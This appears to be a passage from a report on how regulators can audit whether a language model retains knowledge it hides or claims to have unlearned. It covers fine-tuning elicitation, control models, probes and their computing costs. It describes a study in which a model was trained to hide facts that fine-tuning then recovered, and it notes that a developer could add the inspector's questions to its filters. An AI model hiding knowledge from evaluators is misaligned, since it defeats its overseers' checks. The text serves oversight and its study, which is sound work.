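Deeb and Roger ran this comparison with the invented birthdays. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen the birthdays on four-fifths of the list and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, and guessing would give 25%, so learning some of the birthdays didn't help much with the others. In another experiment, they trained a model to hide birthdays that they had good reason to think were still in its weights. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to 83%. New learning alone is very unlikely to explain such a large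 increase.

They had no equivalent control for real historical events, because any large model has probably read about them. For those events, they relied mainly on choosing facts that don't reveal one another. This is reasonable for the years of unrelated events, but would be less convincing for the doses of medicines, which are often similar for drugs of the same type.

As a control, a regulator could use a model released before the drug maker published the leaflet. That model can't have trained on the leaflet, but it may also be weaker and learn less from the same fine-tuning. The regulator could also use an open model such as Olmo 3, whose corpus the inspector can search for the leaflet, but it differs from the suspect model in many other ways. The best control may be a checkpoint of the suspect model from before it trained on the first copy of the leaflet. The developer would need to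 have kept both the checkpoint and the order of the training data, and the inspector would have to make sure that no earlier training document gave the wrong dose.

If no control model exists, the inspector can add invented medicines to the test and assign each a random dose. A fine-tuned model should do no better than chance on these. If it does better, the questions or the fine-tuning examples reveal some of the answers. This check catches mistakes in the test, but it can't show how much a model could infer about a real medicine from related ones.

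### Access and computing

| Test | Access | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded and reversed questions | Ordinary use, with search switched off | Writing the questions and marking the answers |
| First-token cue | Ability to write the start of the model's answer | One extra answer per question |
| Ranking by outputs | Token probabilities | About 1,000 answers per question, all marked |
| Ranking by a probe | Internal activity | The same, plus about 2,000 other questions to train the probe |
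| Elicitation by fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | From one to several hundred good demonstrations |
| Test of unlearning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Hundreds of related facts and about a dozen short training runs |

Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their full test on a frontier model at about $500, or less than 25 cents per fact. That doesn't include creating the questions, for which they used another language model and a series of automatic checks.

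Gekhman and colleagues say their method takes a lot of computation, and they didn't try it on models with more than 9 billion weights. Their test required about 1.7 million answers from each model. An inspector with a single question about the leaflet would need only a thousand answers, but would also have to train the probe for each new model.

Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pre-training. Deeb and Roger's settings involve processing about 45,000 questions, counting repeats, for each unlearned model. If a question averages 100 tokens, that is 4.5 million tokens, or about one seven-millionth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights alone would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning all of them would take several times as much memory. LoRA, which trains only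 a small set of added weights, would reduce this considerably.

The probe and the strongest forms of fine-tuning require the model's weights, which the European Commission can demand in an evaluation. With a developer's fine-tuning service, the inspector doesn't need their own chips, but the developer can see the examples and may block those on dangerous subjects. The developer could also add the test questions to its filters before the inspector has finished. An inspector who has to use such a service would be safer asking the most important questions last.
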